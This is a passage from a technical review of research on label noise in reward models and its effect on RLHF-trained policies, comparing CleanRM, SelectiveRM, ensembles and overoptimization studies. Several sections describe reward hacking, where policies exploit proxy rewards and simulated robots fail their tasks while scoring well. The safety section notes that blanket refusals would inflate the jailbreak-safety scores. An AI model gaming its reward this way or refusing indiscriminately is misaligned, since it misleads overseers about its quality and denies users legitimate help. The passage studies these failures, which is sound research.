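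The method was tested on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by reversing the rewards of individual responses. The table shows final accuracy with Dr. GRPO for Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion).

| False positives, false negatives | Qwen3, uncorrected | Qwen3, corrected | Llama 3.2, uncorrected | Llama 3.2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
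| 10%, 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20%, 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30%, 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40%, 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Lv and colleagues argued that reversing individual rewards would only slow training and barely affect the final result, but the uncorrected columns show large losses. This may be because El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, which has more influence when the reward signal shrinks, while Lv and colleagues did not. The smaller models may also be less tolerant of noise.

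The correction works, but probably by scaling all the rewards rather than by identifying bad ones. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same two error rates for every question, so once Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the correction only multiplies every reward by a constant. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the KL penalty and taking larger training steps. This scaling could also explain why the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on error-free rewards, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to regularisation. Training on error-free rewards with a weaker penalty would test this explanation.

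With either of two real reward models as the checker, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points. AceMath-7B-RM had a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%, while the other reward model had rates of 21.6% and 32.4%. AceMath made fewer errors overall, yet without correction it produced the worse policy for both language models. These rates were measured partly on correct solutions whose numbers had been altered, which may be easier to reject than the policy's own mistakes.

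Zhu and Kang got less encouraging results from a related correction that also assumes random errors. Even with the true error rate, it didn't consistently improve results when half of the answer key was wrong, and it didn't reliably help on BIRD. In both cases, the errors were tied to particular questions, and rescaling the rewards for such a question doesn't change which answer earns the most.

### From answer keys to preference labels

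A wrong entry in an answer key directly affects the rewards for one question. A reward model, however, learns from all the labels together, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a randomly flipped one before the policy starts training. DPO can also average over similar pairs, but it trains the policy directly on the labels, so any wrong label the policy memorises affects the responses users see.

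Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, such as the half-point bonus for longer answers in the earlier example. Even if the bonus makes the reward model misrank only 10% of pairs, the policy can earn it on every prompt, whereas an answer key that is 10% wrong still rewards only correct answers on the other 90% of questions. Tolerance of random flips in RLVR is therefore poor evidence that a policy will tolerate biased preference labels. A wrong answer key is a closer comparison because its errors are also consistent, but they usually favour different answers on different questions, while a length bias favours longer answers on all of them.

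## Experiments that measure both the reward model and the policy

Most of the experiments so far measured either a reward model or a policy. To find out how much a better reward model improves the policy, researchers have to change the labels or the training data, measure the reward model, then train a policy on its scores and measure that too. Studies that do this have had conflicting results. In one, a better reward model raised the share of safe responses by 13 points, but in another, a reward model that scored 19 points higher on a benchmark produced a slightly worse policy.

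### Using a few clean labels to correct the rest

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest policy gains. Its method works on labels that rate a single response as good (1) or bad (0), such as a user's "like". The method needs a small set of trusted labels, perhaps from an expert audit, to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong.

Each response x has two error rates. One, μ(x), is the chance that a good response was recorded as bad, and the other, ν(x), is the chance that a bad one was recorded as good. Training has two stages:

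1. A small network guesses μ and ν for each response and turns the recorded label r into an estimate of the true one, using the formula with which El Mansouri and colleagues corrected rewards: (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). It compares these estimates with the trusted labels using optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. A match costs more if the two responses differ in meaning or in label, and the network adjusts its guesses to lower the total cost.
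2. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss, like the one Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used for random flips, but with separate error rates for each response.

Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if the estimated error rates are right and μ + ν is below 1 for every response. It is less clear how the first stage finds the right rates. For any rates the network guesses within that limit, the correction turns a recorded 1 into 1 or more and a recorded 0 into 0 or less. If the matching penalises squared differences, guessing error rates of zero brings every estimate as close as possible to every trusted label, so the guesses should drift towards zero. The method also rescales the costs within each batch, which may prevent this. The proof that the network can recover the true rates assumes that nearly every response has both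 good and bad responses as close neighbours.

The team tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF. They converted the original ratings to labels of 0 or 1, which they treated as correct. They set aside 5% as trusted labels and flipped some of the rest. To vary the chance of flipping from label to label, they used the predictions of another model trained on the original labels. The noise is therefore simulated, and any mistakes in the original ratings count as correct labels.

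The table shows R² on unflipped test labels. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. TrainRef, another method that uses trusted labels, was the strongest competitor.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
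| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate flip rate for each response accounts for most of the improvement, which is expected because the experimenters deliberately made the flips uneven. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but other methods had a lower average absolute error on each.

The negative R² on HelpSteer may exaggerate how much the flipped labels harm a policy. The reported errors imply that about 90% of its test labels are of the same kind. If a fifth of the labels of each kind flip, the majority's share falls to 74%, and a model that predicted this average for every response would have an R² of −0.28. Plain training could therefore score below zero just by learning the wrong average, without memorising any individual mistakes. In GRPO, an error that shifts every score equally cancels out.

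Correcting the labels helped more than using a bigger model. On SafeRLHF, plain training gave an R² of 0.635 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.673 with the 70-billion-parameter version. CleanRM reached 0.776 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

The method needs few trusted labels. When they were cut to a fifth of their usual number, or 1% of the training data, R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and 0.80 on SafeRLHF at a flip rate of 20%. But none of the roughly 20 competing methods trains on the trusted labels alone. All the main experiments started from an existing reward model, which might learn a good deal from a few thousand clean labels without the noisy ones.

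### What the correction did for safety

For the policy tests, Pan and colleagues trained reward models on the flipped SafeRLHF labels, then used each one to train two policies with GRPO on SafeRLHF prompts. Training used four responses per prompt and lasted only 20 updates.

The test prompts are jailbreaks, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, for instance by asking it to play a character without morals. They come from three collections, HarmBench, FFT and DAN. The table gives the percentage of responses that another language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, judged safe.

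| Policy | Test | Plain training | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 66.5% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 28.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 52.2% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FFT | 39.9% | 55.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DAN | 46.3% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

The gains over plain training range from 11 to 23 points. The HarmBench evaluation uses 2,000 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about one point, and random variation in the choice of prompts can't explain gains this large. Variation between training runs could add to the uncertainty, which matters most for the smaller gaps between CleanRM and TrainRef.

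A policy that refused every request would score 100%, because the judge is told to count any refusal as safe. The reward model was trained only on ratings of how harmful a response was, not how helpful, and the tests don't include harmless requests. Some of the improvement could therefore come from policies that refuse more requests of every kind. The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the unflipped labels, so we can't tell what share of the lost safety CleanRM recovered.

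### The same reward model gain, a different policy gain

Pan and colleagues proposed CleanRM's predecessor, SelectiveRM, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which is also the source of the Cleanlab estimates in the first section. SelectiveRM uses no trusted labels. It matches the recorded labels to the reward model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the labels that fit worst. Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate sets the share left out. The method relies on wrong labels standing out from those of similar responses, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if the errors look like a genuine pattern.

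In the original experiments, with 20% of the labels flipped, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on SafeRLHF. The policies improved much less. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses on HarmBench rose from 72.7% to 74.5%, which is little more than the standard error of the difference. Llama 2 was already at 95.3%, so it had almost no room to improve.

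The *CleanRM* experiments tested SelectiveRM again on SafeRLHF, with newer policies. The reward model improved by nearly the same amount as before, but the policy gained about 2.5 to 3.4 times as much, depending on the test:

| Measure | Original test, Qwen2.5-7B | Later test, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's R² | 0.642 → 0.772 | 0.652 → 0.769 |
| HarmBench | 72.7% → 74.5% | 66.5% → 72.7% |
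| FFT | 21.7% → 26.8% | 28.7% → 43.2% |
| DAN | 65.8% → 68.4% | 59.5% → 66.1% |

Both tests used GRPO with prompts from the same part of SafeRLHF, the same number of updates and the same KL penalty. They differed in the policy, the judge (DeepSeek-V3 in the original) and how the team distributed the flips. R² averages over all the test responses, so two reward models with the same R² can make their mistakes in different places, and some of those mistakes may matter more for a policy facing jailbreaks. The newer policy may also have been easier to change in 20 updates. Either way, one can't predict the policy's gain from the reward model's fit alone, even with the same method and dataset.

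### Two reward models that check each other

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains two reward models side by side on preference pairs, without using trusted labels. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels it fits most easily, and the other model trains on that selection. The remaining 20% or 30% of the batch goes unused. A model that chose its own data would tend to keep the labels that agree with its mistakes, and the exchange is meant to prevent that. Before each pass through the data, the method also sorts the pairs by score gap, largest first.

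The experiment compared 3-billion-parameter Llama models trained on HH-RLHF with and without randomly flipped preference labels. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from HH-RLHF annotators.

| Training method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model that filters its own batches | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
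| One model, pairs sorted, nothing filtered | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models, pairs not sorted | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models, pairs sorted | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The full method gained 11.1 points without any added flips and 9.9 points with 40% of the labels flipped, so catching the added flips can't be the main source of its advantage on HH-RLHF. It may be catching mistakes already in the dataset, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But sorting the pairs, which removes no labels, was enough to gain 7.2 of the 11.1 points.

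Results on Skywork-Reward, a more carefully curated dataset, are better evidence of error correction. The full method gained only 2.3 points on RewardBench with no labels flipped, but 9.4 points with 20% flipped and 8.8 points with 40% flipped. The filter also finds flipped labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, 83% of the pairs that the jointly trained model fit worst were flipped, though the figure for a standard model was 78%.

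The policy experiments fall into three groups, and only one clearly involves added label flips. In the first, the team sorted the original HH-RLHF pairs by how easily a reward model learned them. "Robust" pairs had a low loss throughout training, "non-robust" pairs had a high loss because the model kept ranking the responses opposite to the label, and "ambiguous" pairs had an unstable loss and near-random predictions. The team trained reward models on half-sized subsets of each kind, used them to train policies, and had GPT-4 judge the policies' responses. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

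| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 59.6% | 73.3% |
| Whole dataset | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Non-robust | 45.2% | 57.0% |
| Ambiguous | 39.0% | 52.7% |

A well-chosen half of the data produced better policies than the full dataset. Gooding and Mansoor's policies had not benefited from the pairs annotators agreed on most, but those policies were much smaller and the measure of quality was weaker. The non-robust result suggests that many of the labels the model rejected were not wrong. If most had been wrong, a reward model trained on them should have trained the policy to prefer harmful answers, but the policy's responses won 34% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 20%. Ambiguous pairs did more damage in both tests.

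The second group compares policies trained with PPO on the standard and the jointly trained reward models. In both dialogue and summarisation, GPT-4 preferred the responses from the policy trained on the jointly trained reward model. These runs appear to use the original HH-RLHF labels.

The third group does vary the flip rate, but it trains no reward model. It uses DPO, with two policies that filter each other's preference pairs. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy trained on filtered pairs won 53% of comparisons with ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped and 68.5% when 40% were, again counting ties as half. Its win rate on another test, MT-Bench, rose from 59.5% to 76%. Filtering therefore helped more at the higher flip rate, a pattern that the RewardBench results on HH-RLHF did not show.

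### Better reward models with little effect on the policy

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader set of policy tests. It varied the training data and the size of the reward model, but not the rate of labelling errors. It graded its policy, Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

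They first trained it with DPO on 14 public preference datasets. Its average score was 56.8 before this training. Afterwards it ranged from 51.5 with one set of Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Scores for factual knowledge changed by no more than about a point with any dataset, while those for truthfulness and instruction following improved by more than 8 points with the best ones.

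They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same labels for both:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The datasets rank in the same order under both methods, and the best scores 6.3 points above the worst in each. The choice of data thus affected the policy as much through a reward model as directly, and far more than the choice of algorithm did.

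Much of the gap reflects what the labellers wanted. After DPO on the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. Ivison and colleagues infer that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The policy learned this preference accurately, so correcting random errors in the labels would not change it.

One comparison in the study comes close to changing only the labels, because both versions of the dataset draw on the same prompts and pool of responses. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall score and separate scores for particular qualities. Under DPO, the policy averaged 60.3 when the preferred response was chosen by the overall score and 61.0 when it was chosen by the mean of the separate scores. Correcting the bug that Wu described changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. If the overall scores used here contained that bug, a large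 change in the labels raised the policy's average by only 0.7 points.

Ivison and colleagues started with a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback. They then tried a larger model, a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets, and both changes together. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and by having it choose the best of 16 responses, then used it to train the policy with PPO.

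| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | Policy average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

All three new reward models beat the original on both direct tests, but only one improved the policy's average, by 0.6 points, and most of that gain came from GSM8K. The mixture raised RewardBench accuracy by 18.8 points at the smaller size but made the policy slightly worse. Accuracy on such benchmarks poorly predicts how useful a reward model will be in training, for reasons discussed in the next section.

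Some individual benchmarks changed more than the averages. With the 70-billion-parameter mixture model, the policy's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.1% to 31.6%, although its overall average fell. The best-of-16 column covers only the benchmarks that require longer written answers, while the policy average includes multiple-choice tests that preference training hardly affects. This difference makes the gain look smaller after PPO than in the best-of-16 test.

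The effect was also small when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy replaced the one built on Tülu 2's base model. Switching from an 8-billion-parameter reward model to a 70-billion-parameter one raised the Llama 3 policy's average from 64.9 to 65.8.

The mixture may also have contained worse labels. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy StackExchange data held back the larger model, which has more capacity to fit errors. This explanation would fit Shen and colleagues' finding that flipped labels in HH-RLHF harmed a 7-billion-parameter base model most, but the experiment didn't test it.

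### Why the results differ

The table below sets the main comparisons side by side. Each row starts from the plain reward model in the same study.

| Intervention | Change in the reward model | Change in the policy | How the researchers judged the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanRM, Qwen3-8B policy | R² 0.652 → 0.803 | 66.5% → 79.4% safe | AI judge, HarmBench |
| CleanRM, Llama 3.1 8B policy | R² 0.652 → 0.803 | 52.2% → 69.6% safe | AI judge, HarmBench |
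| SelectiveRM, original test, Qwen2.5-7B policy | R² 0.642 → 0.772 | 72.7% → 74.5% safe | AI judge, HarmBench |
| SelectiveRM, later test, Qwen3-8B policy | R² 0.652 → 0.769 | 66.5% → 72.7% safe | AI judge, HarmBench |
| Two reward models checking each other, original HH-RLHF labels | RewardBench 66.5% → 77.6% | Better dialogue and summaries | GPT-4 comparisons |
| More varied data, 13B reward model | RewardBench 61.0 → 79.8 | Average 62.2 → 61.6 | 11 benchmarks |
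| Larger reward model, same data | RewardBench 61.0 → 73.6 | Average 62.2 → 62.8 | 11 benchmarks |
| Larger reward model and more varied data | RewardBench 61.0 → 73.9 | Average 62.2 → 61.8 | 11 benchmarks |

The results disagree partly because the studies started with labels of different quality. The *CleanRM* and SelectiveRM experiments compare a corrected reward model with one trained on deliberately damaged labels, which left a lot of room for improvement. Ivison and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, the best of their 14 datasets, so adding others could easily lower the average label quality. Zhang and colleagues' DPO results show the same effect within a single study, where filtering helped much more at a flip rate of 40% than with the original labels.

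The breadth of the tests matters at least as much. Safety is one of the six categories in the average that Ivison and colleagues report, so a 13-point gain in safety alone would raise that average by about 2 points. Tülu 2 already scored 91.8 on safety, so even a perfect safety score would have raised its average by only 1.4 points. Narrower tests of other skills can also show large gains. The policy trained with Liu and colleagues' newer reward model scored 9 points higher than the policy trained with the older one, but this was on four chat benchmarks, where preference training has the most influence.

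It also helps to train the policy on prompts that resemble the test and whose answers the reward model can score accurately. In the *CleanRM* experiments, the reward model's training data, the policy's prompts and the tests all concerned harmful requests, although the jailbreak wording differed. Ivison and colleagues got their largest gain under similar conditions. When they took the policy's prompts from GSM8K's training set and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% before PPO to 62%. The best result with UltraFeedback prompts was 58%. With the smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback, maths prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts, probably because that model couldn't score the maths answers well. When the team mixed maths and coding prompts into the general set, the policy's average score fell slightly with every reward model.

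The studies differ in all of these respects, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. Grading the *CleanRM* policies on the 11 broader benchmarks would show whether the correction helps beyond safety, and adding harmless requests to the safety tests would show whether the safer policies had merely learned to refuse.

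## How the reward model's own errors limit the gain

Ivison and colleagues' mixed dataset raised a reward model's RewardBench accuracy by 18.8 points and left the policy slightly worse, while the correction in *CleanRM* made policies much safer. One possible reason is that the two changes removed different kinds of error. A reward model can misjudge a response for three reasons:

- **Label error** comes from wrong labels. If annotators favoured long answers, the reward model scores long answers too high.
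- **Estimation error** comes from having too few pairs. Many scoring rules fit 1,000 correct labels equally well, and which of them the model ends up with is partly chance.
- **Shift error** appears on responses unlike the training data. As the policy trains, it writes more and more responses of kinds that no annotator has compared.

Cleaner labels remove label error. They also reduce estimation error, because randomly flipped labels have much the same effect as a smaller dataset. They help least with shift error, because a correct label on two short answers contains little information about how to score a kind of answer that never appears in the dataset.

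Estimation error and shift error together make up the reward model's own error, which would remain even if every label were right. The larger this error is, the less a developer gains by cleaning the labels.

### The same cleaning, two different gains

Suppose a system uses best-of-16, and the true quality of the responses follows a bell curve with variance 1. Each score is the true quality plus an error, which also follows a bell curve and doesn't depend on quality. The error has two independent parts, one caused by the labels and the other by the model itself, so its total variance, v, is the sum of their variances.

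Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write the accuracy of such a reward model as an integral and solve it numerically. The integral simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − arctan(√v) / π

The average true quality of the chosen response, compared with that of a random one, is

gain = 1.77 / √(1 + v)

where 1.77 is the average of the best of 16 draws from a bell curve, which a perfect reward model would achieve. The table removes a label-caused error of variance 0.5 from two reward models, one with a large error of its own and one with a small error.

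| Model's own error | Label-caused error | Accuracy | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 72% | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 79% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 90% | 1.68 |

Cleaning the labels raises the gain by 12% for the reward model with the large error and by 21% for the other. It removes 20% of the first model's shortfall from a perfect reward model and 78% of the second's. Reducing the weaker model's own error from 1 to 0.1 without cleaning the labels would help it more than cleaning does, raising the gain by 25%.

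Accuracy is a poor measure of these differences. Three extra points of accuracy increase the weak model's gain by 12%, while 11 extra points increase the strong model's gain by 21%. The percentage increase per point is therefore about twice as large for the weak model.

The variances in this example are invented, and the assumption that errors are independent of quality is optimistic. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher true quality on average, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses would beat choosing the best of 16. This doesn't always hold for real reward models.

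### Falling quality with perfect labels

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) removed label error. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's proxy and gold scores.

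The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. It occurred with both PPO and best-of-n. Label error can't have caused it, because every label was correct.

The gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

PPO: gold score = d(α − β log d)

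The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Halving β doubles the highest quality that best-of-n can reach. A policy pushed to twice the peak distance loses everything it had gained.

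Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error. Error that behaves like independent noise, as in the worked example, lowers α because it reduces the slope of the gold score compared with the proxy's score, but it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to shift error, which comes from responses outside the proxy's training data. If they are right, removing random label errors should mainly raise α, and the gold score would still decline at high d.

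An invented example shows how the decline can happen. Suppose a reward model ranks all responses perfectly except for one kind, which makes up one in a thousand. These responses have a true quality of −2, but the reward model scores them above all others. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain one, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. With best-of-16, 1.6% of groups contain one, and the average gain is 1.71 instead of the 1.77 it would be without the error. With best-of-1,000, 63% of groups contain one, and the average gain falls from 3.24 to about −0.07, slightly worse than picking at random. A dataset of 5,000 random pairs would include only about ten of these responses, so even perfect labels might not correct the error.

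Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the size of the proxy and the size of the policy:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Going through the same data four times instead of once changed nothing, whereas four times as much data helped substantially.
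- Larger proxies had a smaller β when trained on the same 90,000 labels. In PPO, α hardly depended on the proxy's size.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More data and a larger proxy reward model both helped, even though the labels were already perfect. A KL penalty, in contrast, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings.

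New labels on the policy's own responses should reduce shift error. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels before each one, would add βd log k to the final gold score, or 1.39βd with four rounds. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that the distances add up and that α and β stay the same in every round. If α stays the same, fresh labels would not repair the damage from noise-like error.

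The gold model is easier to imitate than a person would be. It is a GPT-3 model like the proxies, and reward models built in the same way may share mistakes that don't show up in the gold score. Gao and colleagues also note that their experiment omits the gap between labels and what people want. The total error against human judgement is therefore probably larger than the error they measured.

### Robots that pass the test and fail the task

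Shift error is easier to see in simulated robots because one can watch what the policy does. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between recorded movements, all labelled correctly according to a known reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The table shows how often each policy completed the task.

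| Task | Reward model accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one. The failing policies had therefore optimised the learned reward well, and they failed because that reward was wrong.

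In nearly all the feeding robot's recorded movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. On those movements, "the further back the spoon, the better" works almost as well as "the closer to the mouth, the better", and the network learned something like the first rule. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the patient's head. Every label was correct, but too few examples had the spoon behind the head to rule out the wrong rule.

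These networks had only two hidden layers and no pretraining. A language model is pretrained on a great deal of text about what makes an answer good, so it should be less likely to learn a rule this crude from preference pairs. But a preference for long answers can arise in the same way if longer answers in the training data happen to be better and the policy later writes answers far longer than any of those.

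### What flipped labels add to the model's own error

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with public models and two sets of labels, one correct and one with 25% of the labels flipped. On each set they trained groups of five reward models, using the same pairs in different orders and different random starting values in the final layer. When the five disagree about a response, some of them must be wrong, so their disagreement is a rough measure of error. It misses any mistake that all five share, such as a bias learned from the labels.

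With correct labels, the five reward models disagreed little at first, but their disagreement rose almost threefold as PPO trained the policy to maximise their average score. Since no label was wrong, this increase must come from the reward models' own error on the policy's new responses. With flipped labels, the disagreement started much higher because of the flips and then rose about 2.5 times.

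Both grew by a similar factor, so the increase was larger in absolute terms with flipped labels. Flips therefore seem to make the errors on unfamiliar responses worse too, so we can't treat label-caused error as a fixed amount added to the rest. In the worked example, if the weaker reward model's own error triples from 1 to 3 during training while the label-caused error stays at 0.5, cleaning the labels raises the gain by only 6%, down from 12%. If the label-caused error also triples, cleaning raises the gain by 17%.

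When Coste and colleagues used the average score of five reward models for best-of-n, the gold score did not fall with correct labels but eventually fell with flipped ones. Combining the five models improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single model with correct labels, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. The 30% must come from reducing the models' own error, because the labels were correct. The larger percentage with flipped labels suggests that part of the damage from flips varies between training runs and so averages out, though the same gain is also a larger percentage of a lower starting score.

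Tien and colleagues found a more surprising effect of noisy labels when they simulated annotators who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and so make most of their mistakes on close pairs. In one set of runs, these annotators mislabelled less than 3% of the data. The researchers then compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences which can't affect the best policy. The table gives the EPIC distances for the feeding task. A distance of 0 means a perfect match.

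| Labels | Distance on the training data | Distance on the policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the movements the policy produced. A developer who compared the two rewards only on the training data would have chosen the worse one.

The advantage on the training data probably arises because error-free labels show only which movement is better, not by how much. Labels from the Bradley–Terry formula sometimes favour the worse of two similar movements, and these reversals contain information about how small the gap is. This explanation wouldn't apply to uniform flips, which are equally likely whether the gap is large or small.

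It is less clear why the noisy reward did worse on the policy's data. In the feeding task, the policy trained on it moved much further from the training data (a KL divergence of 13.2, compared with 4.7 for the error-free reward), so it may simply have reached situations less like those in the training data. But in one version of the reaching task, noise slightly reduced the divergence. The EPIC distances differ by only about 0.03 and are averages of three runs on a single task, so they are better evidence that such a reversal can happen than that it is typical.

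Tien and colleagues report that adding noisy comparisons appeared to make the policy worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed about the same. If estimation error were the only problem, more data should have helped.

### Why accuracy predicts policy quality poorly

Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's result when reward models differ mainly in label noise. They trained ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same preference pairs, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the proxy's accuracy against the gold model on RewardBench. They also measured the gold reward the policy gained by optimising the proxy, as a share of what it gained by optimising the gold model directly.

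The rank correlation between a proxy reward model's accuracy and the policy's result was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though 0.753 seems too high for that description. Still, proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies, and the most accurate proxy often didn't produce the best policy.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the 90 combinations come from only ten reward models. In a later comparison with the same reward models, the correlation for PPO without a KL penalty was 0.484, compared with 0.610 in the earlier one. With a penalty of 0.05, it was 0.669. Accuracy on ordinary pairs should better predict the result for a policy that stays near its starting point, because such a policy produces fewer unfamiliar responses. However, the gap between 0.484 and 0.669 is not much larger than the gap between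 the two results without a penalty.

Flipped labels are also a favourable case for accuracy as a predictor of the policy's performance, since the flip rate affects both. Wen and colleagues ran two other tests, one varying the amount of training data and the other varying the reward model's size. The correlation was much lower when the amount of data varied than when the size did. They suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy to rank reliably.

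The choice of test pairs also matters. Accuracy was most informative for PPO when the pairs compared a very good response with a middling one, and for best-of-n when they compared a middling response with a poor one. PPO moves the policy further, so its later training depends on telling good responses apart. A benchmark in which one answer is obviously bad doesn't test this.

The topic of the test prompts mattered for best-of-n. The reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with the policy's results on mathematics, but its accuracy on code prompts had a correlation of only 0.244. With PPO, even accuracy on mathematics barely predicted those results, with a correlation of 0.145.

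#### Do moderately accurate reward models work best?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained T5 policies of three sizes to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. For each of these three criteria, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

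The experiment's design can't support such a general conclusion. Chen and colleagues varied accuracy by stopping reward model training at different points, which also changes how far apart the models' scores are and how confident the models become. Other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, graded the policies. These graders were hardly more accurate than the best models under test, which reached about 69%, 77% and 70%. The experiment also used a single dataset and stopped PPO once the policy had moved a certain distance from its starting point, a limit that a reward model could reach sooner if it pushed the policy harder.

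Their explanation is that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't separate overfitting from the effects of score size. Scores from the most successful reward model varied more than those from the most accurate one in the relevance and completeness tasks, but less in the factuality task.

#### Better benchmarks help with best-of-n more than with training

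Newer benchmarks are designed to predict the policy's results more directly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared benchmark scores with best-of-n results for 113 reward models and found a strong relationship. For RLHF training, another important factor was whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of base models. A reward model's single accuracy figure can't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on the policy.

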